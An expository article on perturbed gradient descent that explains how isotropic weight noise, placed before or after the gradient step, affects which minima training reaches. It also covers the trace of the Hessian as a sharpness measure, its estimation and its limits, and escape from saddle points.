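# Isotropic noise in perturbed gradient descent: which minima it reaches and how it changes the trace of the Hessian

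## What is perturbed gradient descent, and where does the noise go?

Perturbed gradient descent (PGD) is a family of training methods that perturb a model's weights with small random noise during gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent is deterministic, so the same starting weights always lead to the same final ones. The noise can move training away from points where it would otherwise have stopped, and can lead it to a different solution. The noise is isotropic when it has mean zero and covariance σ²I, which makes its variance the same in every direction. Each weight's perturbation then has typical size σ and is uncorrelated with the others.

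Two methods are called perturbed gradient descent. One adds noise to the weights after each step and leaves it there. The other adds noise to the weights only while computing the gradient, then removes it. This difference changes which solutions training tends to reach.

### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly a model with weights w fits its training data. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way:

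w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. For a single weight with loss w², the slope is 2w, so with η = 0.1 the weight goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and so on towards zero.

The steps stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) use the standard classification, in which a stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, a local maximum if no nearby point has a higher one, and a saddle point otherwise. For example, x² + 3y² has a minimum at the origin, while x² − 3y² has a saddle point there because it rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent that starts exactly on the x-axis converges to this saddle point.

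The gradient is zero in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For x² + 3y², the Hessian has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions (2 along x, 6 along y), and its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, here 8. For the saddle x² − 3y², the eigenvalues are 2 and −6 and the trace is −4. At a minimum no eigenvalue can be negative, so a small trace means every curvature is small. In *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024) measure sharpness by the trace, as does much of the theory of noisy training.

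Curvature also limits the step size η. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so gradient descent cannot converge to it.

### Why there are many minima to choose from

A bowl like x² + 3y² has one lowest point, but the loss of a large neural network usually has a continuum of them. This is because each training example with a numerical target imposes one equation on the weights, which is that the output equals the target. With n weights and d examples, there are d equations in n unknowns. Each equation normally removes one dimension, leaving an (n − d)-dimensional surface of weights that fit the data perfectly.

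Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activation functions, up to an arbitrarily small change in the data. Cooper also shows that the surface is non-empty for a class of feedforward networks whose last hidden layer is wide enough. At a typical point on the surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The zeros correspond to directions along the surface. A network with a million weights and ten thousand examples would have 990,000 zero eigenvalues.

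Cooper's result concerns the dimension of this set, which could still consist of several disconnected pieces. For two-layer networks with more units than they need, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes a set of global minima made up of many intersecting flat subspaces and shows that this set is connected. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) cites findings that most Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum are close to zero and that essentially no barriers separate the minima that training reaches from different starting points.

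A connected set of this kind is a valley of minima. The loss is the same everywhere along the valley floor, but the d positive eigenvalues can vary, so one part may be much sharper than another. Anything that moves the weights along the floor, including noise, affects which solution training reaches.

### The smallest example

All of this already happens with two weights and one constraint. Ahn and colleagues use the loss

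L(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂ − 1)²

which is what a model gets if it multiplies its input by x₁ and then by x₂, and has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The minima are the curve x₁x₂ = 1. It has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and each branch is a valley.

The gradient is 2(x₁x₂ − 1) times the vector (x₂, x₁). The Hessian has 2x₂² and 2x₁² on its diagonal and 4x₁x₂ − 2 in the other two places. On the valley floor its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(x₁² + x₂²), so the second of these is also the trace:

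| Minimum | Trace of the Hessian |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8.5 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200.02 |

The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss from 0 to 0.01 at (1, 1), but from 0 to 1 at (10, 0.1).

(Conventions vary here. Ahn and colleagues divide the trace by the number of weights, which gives 2 at (1, 1). *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) puts a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which halves every eigenvalue.)

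The origin is a saddle point, because the gradient vanishes there and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The trace there is 0, lower than at any minimum. A low trace therefore indicates a flat minimum only if the point is a minimum, so the useful comparison is between points on the valley floor.

With very small steps, the starting point determines where plain gradient descent ends up. In the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, x₁² and x₂² both change at the rate −4(x₁x₂ − 1)x₁x₂, so their difference x₁² − x₂² stays constant. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) calls this difference the imbalance. If the imbalance is Δ at the start, the path can only end where x₁x₂ = 1 and x₁² − x₂² = Δ, and the trace there is 2√(Δ² + 4). For example, gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) leads to (1, 1), with trace 4, from (2, 0) to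 about (2.06, 0.49), with trace 8.9, and from (10, 0) almost exactly to (10, 0.1), with trace 200.

With finite steps, the imbalance is only approximately conserved. According to *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), each step on this problem multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − 4η²(x₁x₂ − 1)², in the present notation. Over a whole run from (2, 0) with η = 0.01, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.25%, from 4 to roughly 3.99. But with large steps, *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* describes a regime in which unbalanced starting points reach perfect balance without noise. So an experiment has to rule out step size as the cause before a flatter minimum can be attributed to noise.

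*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved a similar result for networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. For each hidden neuron, gradient flow exactly preserves the difference between the squared size of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing weights. If all the weights start small, these differences stay small. In the two-weight example, a start close to the origin therefore leads close to a flattest point even without noise. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) finds the same for a product of several scalar weights, where the balanced minimum is the flattest as measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Noise can make the most difference when the starting weights are unbalanced.

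### The two update rules

Write ξ for a fresh random perturbation with covariance σ²I, drawn anew at every step. The two rules are:

| Placement | Update |
| --- | --- |
| Noise after the step | w ← w − η∇L(w) + ξ |
| Noise before the gradient | w ← w − η∇L(w + ξ) |

The first rule keeps the perturbation in the weights, so the next step starts from the perturbed weights. The second rule uses the perturbed weights w + ξ only to compute the gradient, then takes the step from the unperturbed w.

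Suppose the weights are at the minimum (10, 0.1), the step size is 0.001, and the perturbation is 0.01 in both weights. The gradient at the minimum is zero, so adding the noise after the step moves the weights to (10.01, 0.11). If the noise is added before the gradient is computed, the gradient is taken at (10.01, 0.11), where it is about (0.02, 2.02), and the step from the original point leads to about (9.99998, 0.09798). The first weight barely moves, while the second moves by 0.002, opposite to the perturbation, because the loss is much steeper along the second weight.

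The two placements differ most where the loss is perfectly flat. Noise added after the step makes the weights follow a random walk. With σ = 0.01, each weight typically drifts a distance of about 1 over ten thousand steps. Noise added before the gradient is computed has no effect, because the slope is also zero at the perturbed point. This difference matters a good deal in practice because valleys have many nearly flat directions.

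### One name for both

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, say that "PGD" covers both rules. Other papers mostly use the name for one rule and don't mention the other. Jin and colleagues, who study escape from saddle points, mean noise added after the step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Gradient Descent Converges to Flat Minima for Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, use "Perturbed GD" for noise added before the gradient is computed. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) uses "weight-perturbed SGD" for the same placement when the gradient comes from a random sample of the data, and gives "randomized smoothing" as another name. Results for both placements can appear in the same paragraph, as in the overview of noise injection in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at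 the Edge of Stability* (2025), which goes from escaping saddle points to penalising curvature.

The phrase "adding noise to the gradient" can mislead readers about where the noise enters. Jin and colleagues use the update w ← w − η(∇L(w) + ξ), which computes the gradient at the unperturbed weights and then adds a random vector ξ. This is the same as taking an ordinary gradient step and then adding −ηξ to the weights. The Langevin method, named after a physical model of a particle under random collisions, also adds noise after the step. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares it with adding noise before computing the gradient.

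The factor η matters when comparing results. In the formula of Jin and colleagues, ξ has covariance (r²/d)I, where d is now the number of weights and r the overall size of the noise. The perturbation to each weight therefore has standard deviation σ = ηr/√d. Halving the step size while keeping r fixed also halves the injected noise, whereas under the rule in the table above the noise would stay the same. A variant of the method perturbs the weights only when the gradient is small and enough steps have passed since the last perturbation. Jin and colleagues analyse this variant because its proof is simpler.

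One more name turns out to be an old acquaintance. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, reserve "PGD" for noise after the step and propose "Anti-PGD", which adds each new perturbation and subtracts the previous one:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ

The noise added at consecutive steps is then negatively correlated, which is why it is called "anticorrelated noise". Let zₙ = wₙ − ξₙ be the weights without their latest perturbation. Substituting gives zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η∇L(zₙ + ξₙ), which is the update for adding noise before computing the gradient. The two methods are the same process, except that one records the weights with the current perturbation and the other records them without it.

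### What "at convergence" means when the noise never stops

Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size can settle at a point, but with constant noise the weights generally keep fluctuating. Take a single weight with loss ½w², step size η = 0.1 and noise standard deviation σ = 0.1. If the noise is added to the weight after each step, the weight fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the noise only shifts the point where the gradient is computed, the standard deviation is about 0.023.

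Fluctuations that are small in one direction add up over many. In the example with noise after the step, the average loss is 0.026 above its minimum; with a thousand such directions, it is 26 above. Orvieto and colleagues had this problem when they trained an 18-layer image classifier with Anti-PGD. The noise kept the weights spread so widely around a minimum that accuracy and trace were hard to evaluate. They switched the noise off after 250 passes through the data, let the optimiser settle into the nearest minimum, and measured both there.

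That is one usable meaning of "at convergence". The other is a long-run average of the loss or the trace, taken while the noise is still on. Averaging the weights themselves doesn't work because valleys bend, so the average can fall outside the valley, where the loss is high. For example, the midpoint of the minima (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is (5.05, 5.05), where the two-weight loss is about 600.

Theorems about PGD often don't guarantee that the weights settle at a single point. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the weights will visit a point with a tiny gradient and no strongly negative curvature at least once in a given number of steps. If the run is twice as long, half of the points visited will qualify. Liu and colleagues show that the weights stay close to a balanced solution for a long but finite number of steps. Results in which the weights approach a single point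 typically let the step size shrink to zero, and Shalova and colleagues warn that this can produce different behaviour from a fixed step size.

The loss can level off before the weights have converged. Shalova and colleagues describe two phases of training with noise. First the weights drop quickly to the set of minima, where plain gradient descent would stop. Then, for some kinds of noise, they keep moving along that set much more slowly, while the loss hardly changes. Someone who stops the run when the loss levels off may miss this second phase, during which the noise determines which of the minima the weights reach.

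## Why is the trace of the Hessian used to measure sharpness?

Ranking the points on a valley floor by sharpness requires a single number for how steeply the loss rises around each one. The Hessian contains this information, but it has as many eigenvalues as the network has weights. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is the natural choice for isotropic noise because the average rise in the loss depends on the eigenvalues only through that sum.

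### The average rise in the loss

For a small perturbation ξ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + ξ) ≈ L(w) + ξᵀ∇L(w) + ½ξᵀHξ

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes. (Elsewhere it still averages to zero, because ξ has mean zero.) The last term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ over all pairs of weights. Since isotropic noise has covariance σ²I, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian remain:

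average of L(w + ξ) − L(w) ≈ (σ²/2)·Tr H

For the two-weight loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², perturbing the weights at a minimum raises the loss by an average of exactly σ²(x₁² + x₂²) + σ⁴, if the two perturbations are independent. The first term is the trace formula's estimate, and σ⁴ is its error. With σ = 0.01, the loss rises on average by 0.0002 at (1, 1) and by 0.01 at (10, 0.1), and the error is 10⁻⁸. With σ = 1, the formula gives a rise of 2 at (1, 1), but the true average is 3.

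In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju tested how small the noise has to be in real networks. They fine-tuned pretrained networks, then averaged the change in training loss over 100 samples of Gaussian noise added to the final weights. This average differed from (σ²/2)·Tr H by less than 3%. They used a different range of σ for each architecture because the networks' weights differ in scale, so what counts as small noise depends on the network.

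Some researchers fix the length of the perturbation instead of its variance per weight. If ξ has length ε and a uniformly random direction, each of the n weights gets variance ε²/n, and the loss rises by (ε²/2n)·Tr H on average. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) therefore interpret Tr H/n as the mean curvature along a random direction. Ahn and colleagues divide by n to put models of different sizes on the same scale, though this doesn't make them fully comparable. Across nine pretrained language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, O'Neill and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between model size and a closely related per-weight trace.

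The trace is the relevant measure because the noise is isotropic. For noise with a general covariance Σ, the same derivation gives an average rise in loss of ½Tr(ΣH), which weights each curvature by the strength of the noise in that direction. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) makes this point about stochastic gradient descent, where different assumptions about the noise covariance lead to different Hessian statistics. For example, if the covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the relevant quantity is Tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which gives much more weight to directions of high curvature.

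### Worst direction, average direction and volume

The most common alternative to the trace is the largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. The two measures can disagree about which of two minima is sharper. For example, in a space of 1,000 weights, one minimum might have a single eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0, while another has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.01 has a typical length of about 0.32 in this space, and the table also shows the effect of a perturbation of that length in the steepest direction.

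| | One eigenvalue of 100 | 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average rise in the loss | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Rise in the steepest direction | 5 | 0.05 |
| Pseudo-determinant | 100 | 1 |

The second minimum is ten times sharper than the first when measured by the trace, but the first is a hundred times sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue. The measures disagree because a random perturbation in 1,000 dimensions has only about a thousandth of its squared length along any one direction, so it usually moves very little along the first minimum's single steep direction. An adversary who could choose the direction would choose the steep one.

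The choice of measure therefore depends on what perturbs the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is close to the adversary's case because it computes the training gradient at a nearby point where the loss is particularly high. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* contrasts SAM's bias towards a low λₘₐₓ with the trace penalty that random perturbations produce. Ahn and colleagues preferred the trace partly because earlier studies had found only a limited correlation between λₘₐₓ and performance on new data.

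The largest eigenvalue still matters because it alone determines the largest stable step size, 2/λₘₐₓ. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) recommends the trace for judging stability too, because at a minimum of the loss it can't be smaller than λₘₐₓ. Any step size below 2 divided by the trace is therefore stable, but this limit can be much stricter than necessary. In the second column of the table, it is 0.002, although any step size below 2 would be stable.

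The pseudo-determinant, the product of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues, reflects the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss stays within ε of its minimum up to a distance of √(2ε/λ), so the region's cross-section has a volume proportional to one over the square root of the pseudo-determinant. This volume matters when noise stays in the weights and moves them through the region.

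A minimum can have a low trace and a high pseudo-determinant. Eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 have a sum of 10.1 and a product of 1, while eigenvalues of 2 and 2 have a sum of 4 and a product of 4, so the first pair is sharper by the trace but flatter by the pseudo-determinant. The pseudo-determinant is also only meaningful for comparing minima with the same number of non-zero eigenvalues, and the two in the table have different numbers. Doubling the loss would change their pseudo-determinants to 200 and 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which reverses their order without changing the geometry.

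In the two-weight example, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue at each minimum, so all three measures are equal there. The example illustrates a valley well, but it can't show these differences.

### What the trace measures in a fitted model

For squared loss, the trace has a more concrete meaning. Suppose the model has one numerical output f(x), and the loss is the average of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over d training examples. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives

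H = (1/d) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/d) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)

If the model fits every example exactly, all the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ are zero and the second sum disappears, a step that *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) uses in a proof about noisy data. The trace of ∇f∇fᵀ is the squared length of ∇f, so

Tr H = (1/d) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

This is the mean squared gradient norm of the model's outputs. It measures how strongly the predictions on the training examples respond to small changes in the weights. In the two-weight example the output is x₁x₂ and its gradient is (x₂, x₁), with squared norm x₁² + x₂². The trace is twice that because the loss there has no factor of ½.

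The identity also explains why the stochastic version of SAM is biased toward a low trace rather than a low λₘₐₓ, as shown in a proof cited by Ahn and colleagues. For a single fitted example, the Hessian is ∇f∇fᵀ, which has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Averaging these traces over examples gives the trace of the full Hessian.

With other losses, or before the model fits the data, the trace can change even when the gradient norm of the model's outputs does not. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. With two classes, each example's contribution to the Hessian includes a factor p(1 − p), where p is that probability. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. So the trace can fall because the model becomes more confident, even if its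 outputs are as sensitive to the weights as before.

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) gives an example of this problem. Its experiments trained an 18-layer image classifier at several learning rates and measured the gradient norm and the trace of the Hessian at a running average of the weights. Higher learning rates led to lower gradient norms, but the final Hessian traces had no meaningful ranking.

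O'Neill and colleagues derive a similar identity for language models. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of one). With g = ∇log p, the Hessian of this loss is ggᵀ − ∇²p/p. When we average over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, each token's weight p cancels the division by p, so the second term becomes minus the sum of ∇²p over all tokens. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The average Hessian is therefore the average of ggᵀ, and its trace is the average squared length of g.

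O'Neill and colleagues estimate this average from 64 gradients, taken at four positions in each of 16 texts, without computing any second derivatives. The average equals the trace of the Hessian if the model's predictions match the true distribution of the data. Otherwise it equals the trace of a different matrix, the Fisher information, and is only a stand-in for the Hessian's trace. It was only a stand-in for the nine pretrained models above, because they were far from fitting the test data.

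### Estimating the trace without the Hessian

In general there is no such shortcut, and the Hessian is far too large to write down. A single 4096 × 4096 weight matrix has about 17 million weights, so its Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Hutchinson's estimator, which dates from 1989, avoids this with the same algebra as the derivation above. Draw a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute

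zᵀHz = Tr H + Σ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, with the sum over i ≠ j

The diagonal terms of zᵀHz add up to the trace of H because every zᵢ² is 1. The other terms average to zero because the signs of the zᵢ are independent. Averaging zᵀHz over several such vectors, called probes, therefore estimates the trace.

Each probe needs only the vector Hz, not H itself. One way to get it is to compute the gradient, take its dot product with z, and differentiate the result again. Another is to compare two gradients:

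Hz ≈ (∇L(w + εz) − ∇L(w − εz))/(2ε)

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the second method and find that it takes little more compute than the two gradients. An estimate with 100 probes therefore takes about as much compute as 200 gradients on the same data.

The error of a single probe depends on the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. The variance of zᵀHz is twice the sum of their squares. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, all four entries of the Hessian are 2, so a probe gives either 0 or 8, which average to the trace, 4. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.02 and 200 and the other two are still 2, so a probe gives either 196.02 or 204.02, both within about 2% of the trace.

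Gaussian probes also work, but the Hessian's diagonal entries then add to the variance. At (10, 0.1), the standard deviation rises from 4 with ±1 probes to 283 with Gaussian probes. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) favors ±1 probes because they avoid this added variance, an advantage that is greatest when the Hessian is nearly diagonal.

Halving the error in Hutchinson's estimate of the trace takes four times as many independent probes. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) states a bound of this kind for matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) uses 500 probes to compare Hutchinson's method with exact computation. The trace is often easier to estimate for large Hessians than for small ones, because the errors from many directions partly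 cancel. With one Gaussian probe, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of only 4.5% if the Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, but 141% if it has a single non-zero eigenvalue.

This cancellation does not help when the trace is close to zero. At the saddle point of the two-weight loss, the eigenvalues 2 and −2 add up to 0, but each ±1 probe gives 4 or −4.

### Large language models

Measuring curvature is harder in large language models, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical reasons. Fast code for attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens, usually doesn't provide second derivatives. Iterative methods for finding λₘₐₓ can need hundreds of products Hz and may still fail to converge. As a result, most earlier studies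 used models with around 10 million parameters. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) used a simpler implementation of attention to measure the trace, because the fast one didn't provide second derivatives. It also used the same batches of data for every model and probe, so that differences in the data wouldn't be mistaken for differences in sharpness.

Kalra and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian. They find the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss, and define "critical sharpness" as two divided by this learning rate. Computing it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, and they measured it in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness measures curvature along the direction of the training step, so it can't stand in for the trace. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's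 eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. A thousand moderately curved directions in which the gradient has no component would add to the trace but leave critical sharpness unchanged.

Comparing gradients works when second derivatives are unavailable, and Granziol and Juarev show that it is practical for a model with 32 billion parameters. One product Hz took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs with a batch of 80, so a hundred probes would take about 37 minutes. The drawback is rounding error, which dominates the difference between the two gradients if ε is too small. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. Granziol and Juarev estimate that with the best ε, the typical error is around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic but 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

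In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) call trace estimators "unstable and prohibitively expensive" for large language models. They wanted to predict the results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs from 100 training steps each, so even a few minutes per measurement would have added up. They instead added Gaussian noise to the weights and averaged the rise in the loss.

At a minimum and with small noise, however, that average is (σ²/2)·Tr H, so it also measures the trace. Estimating it takes much less compute because each sample needs only one evaluation of the loss and no gradients. There is little reason to expect the estimate to be more stable, because each sample varies as much as a Gaussian probe does. After only 100 steps, the gradient is also generally not zero, so the gradient term of the expansion adds more variation.

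The complaint about instability is more convincing for models that are far from a minimum, where positive and negative curvatures cancel in the trace but not in the error of its estimate. Granziol and Juarev estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia, and found very large negative eigenvalues. For such a model, the trace is hard to estimate precisely, and a low value wouldn't show that the loss is flat.

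### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that even a perfectly measured trace can differ between minima that compute the same function, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In the two-weight example, the model returns its input unchanged at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two minima make identical predictions on all data, but their traces are 4 and about 200.

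The same happens in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. If all the weights into a hidden layer grow by a factor α and all the weights out of it shrink by the same factor, the network computes the same function as before. Let T₁ be the part of the trace that comes from the incoming weights and T₂ the part from the outgoing ones. After the rescaling, the trace is

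T₁/α² + α²T₂

This grows without limit as α becomes very small or very large, if T₁ and T₂ are both positive. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one with λₘₐₓ as large as desired. The trace at any minimum is never smaller than λₘₐₓ, so it can also be made as large as desired.

The same objection applies to other measures of sharpness. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once. Dinh and colleagues show that if flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, then every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. They conclude that flatness can't explain performance on new data unless one also specifies and justifies the coordinates in which to measure it.

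*Minimum sharpness* (2021) makes the measure independent of the rescaling by taking its smallest value over all rescaled versions of a network. For one hidden layer, the smallest value of the expression above is 2√(T₁T₂). At (10, 0.1) the two parts are 0.02 and 200, so this minimum is 4, the same as at (1, 1).

Another way is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights, for instance by multiplying each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of its weight. In the two-weight example, this also gives 4 at every minimum. It corresponds to noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the weight, so the noise on a weight of 10 is typically a hundred times as large as on a weight of 0.1. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* likewise uses a "relative flatness" that it constructs from the trace.

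Rescaling-invariant measures suit questions about the function that a network computes, for which the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. They are unsuitable for predicting how isotropic noise affects training. That effect depends on the coordinates, because the noise has the same size in every weight, however large or small the weight is. At σ = 0.01, the noise raises the average loss fifty times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), although a rescaling-invariant measure gives the two points the same sharpness.

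*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) shows experimentally that ordinary training depends on the coordinates too. The experiment rescales one layer with α = 5 partway through a run and compensates in the next. The function stays the same, but the gradients become so large that they can move stochastic gradient descent out of the set of weights that compute that function. This agrees with the calculation by Dinh and colleagues, in which the rescaling divides one layer's gradient by α and multiplies the other's by α.

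In some architectures, one layer's weights can be rescaled without adjusting any others. Batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs over a batch of data, cancels any change in the scale of the weights just before it. Multiplying those weights by α therefore leaves the function unchanged but divides their part of the trace by α², so a large enough α brings that part arbitrarily close to zero. The trace may therefore fall during training only because the weights have grown.

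## How does noise move training away from saddle points and between separate minima?

The original purpose of PGD was to escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero even though the loss can still fall. A simple example is

L(x, y) = ½(x² − y²)

which has a saddle point at the origin. The gradient is (x, −y), so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the weights converge to the saddle point. If a perturbation moves y to 0.001, then with η = 0.1 it grows by 10% per step and passes 1 after 73 steps.

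The size of the perturbation has little effect on the escape time because y grows exponentially. A perturbation a thousand times smaller, 10⁻⁶, only lengthens the escape to 145 steps. If fresh noise with σ = 0.001 is added after every step, y typically reaches 1 after about 65 steps. Adding the noise before computing the gradient also works here, but it moves y by ηξ instead of ξ. This is ten times less, so the escape takes about 24 more steps.

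### How quickly PGD escapes

Ge, Huang and colleagues proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) that noise makes this escape reliable. Their method adds a random vector of length 1 to the gradient at every step. They assume that every saddle point is strict, meaning that the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue, as in the example. With high probability, the weights then come within roughly √η of some local minimum after on the order of 1/η² steps.

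That number also depends on the number of weights, n. According to Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, the bound grows at least as fast as n⁴, which makes it useless for a network with a million weights. They reduced this to a power of log n with a method that adds noise only when it is needed:

1. Run plain gradient descent until the gradient is small.
2. Add one random perturbation, drawn uniformly from a small ball.
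3. Run plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the loss has fallen by less than a set amount, return the point from before the perturbation. Otherwise continue.

The method returns an approximate second-order stationary point. An exact one has zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues, so it is a local minimum if all saddle points are strict. The approximate version allows a gradient of length up to ε and eigenvalues down to −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change with position. For example, with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, no eigenvalue can be below −0.01.

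The number of steps is at most of order

(ℓ(L(w₀) − L*)/ε²) · log⁴(nℓΔ/(ε²δ))

Here w₀ is the starting point, L* is the lowest possible loss, Δ is an upper bound on L(w₀) − L*, ℓ bounds the curvature, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first factor is the classical bound on the number of steps plain gradient descent needs to find a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle point. Avoiding saddle points therefore multiplies the bound by only the logarithmic factor.

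The dependence on n is weak because few perturbations leave gradient descent stuck. Around a saddle point with one negative eigenvalue, the starting points from which it stays stuck form a thin sheet, which Jin and colleagues compare to a pancake. They prove that two points in the perturbation ball can't both be stuck if they are more than a small fraction of r/√n apart along the escape direction, where r is the radius of the ball. A random perturbation typically has a component of about r/√n in that direction, so it rarely lands in the sheet. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.001 spread over a million weights has a component of about 10⁻⁶ along y, and the escape takes 145 steps instead of 73.

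Jin and colleagues (2019) explain why the quadratic approximation is good enough. Over t steps, gradient descent moves a distance of at most √(2ηt) times the square root of the fall in loss. If the loss falls very little, the weights therefore stay close to the saddle point, where the Hessian is nearly constant and any displacement along the escape direction grows exponentially. This growth soon contradicts the weights staying close, so the loss must fall. The same paper extends the guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, to Gaussian noise added after every step.

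These proofs assume a single limit ℓ on the curvature everywhere, which excludes even a loss like x⁴. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) proves a version for a wider class of losses, with constants that depend on the loss at the starting weights.

### Whether the noise is necessary

In practice, training rarely starts exactly on the line y = 0. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2016 result that if plain gradient descent starts from random weights and converges, it reaches a second-order stationary point with probability one, but the result doesn't limit how long this takes. The paper constructs a smooth loss on n weights for which plain gradient descent, started uniformly at random in a cube, stays away from every local minimum for a number of steps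 exponential in n, while PGD needs only polynomially many steps to reach one.

Their loss has 2ⁿ symmetric minima, and the weights pass n saddle points in turn on the way to one of them. While gradient descent is leaving one saddle point, it also moves closer to the line that leads into the next one. If each step at the first saddle point multiplies the escaping weight by 1.5 and halves the weight that has to grow at the second, then each step at the first adds about 1.7 steps at the second. If the same ratio holds at every later saddle point, the tenth delay is about 125 times the first. PGD avoids this build-up because each new perturbation restores the displacement to the size of the noise.

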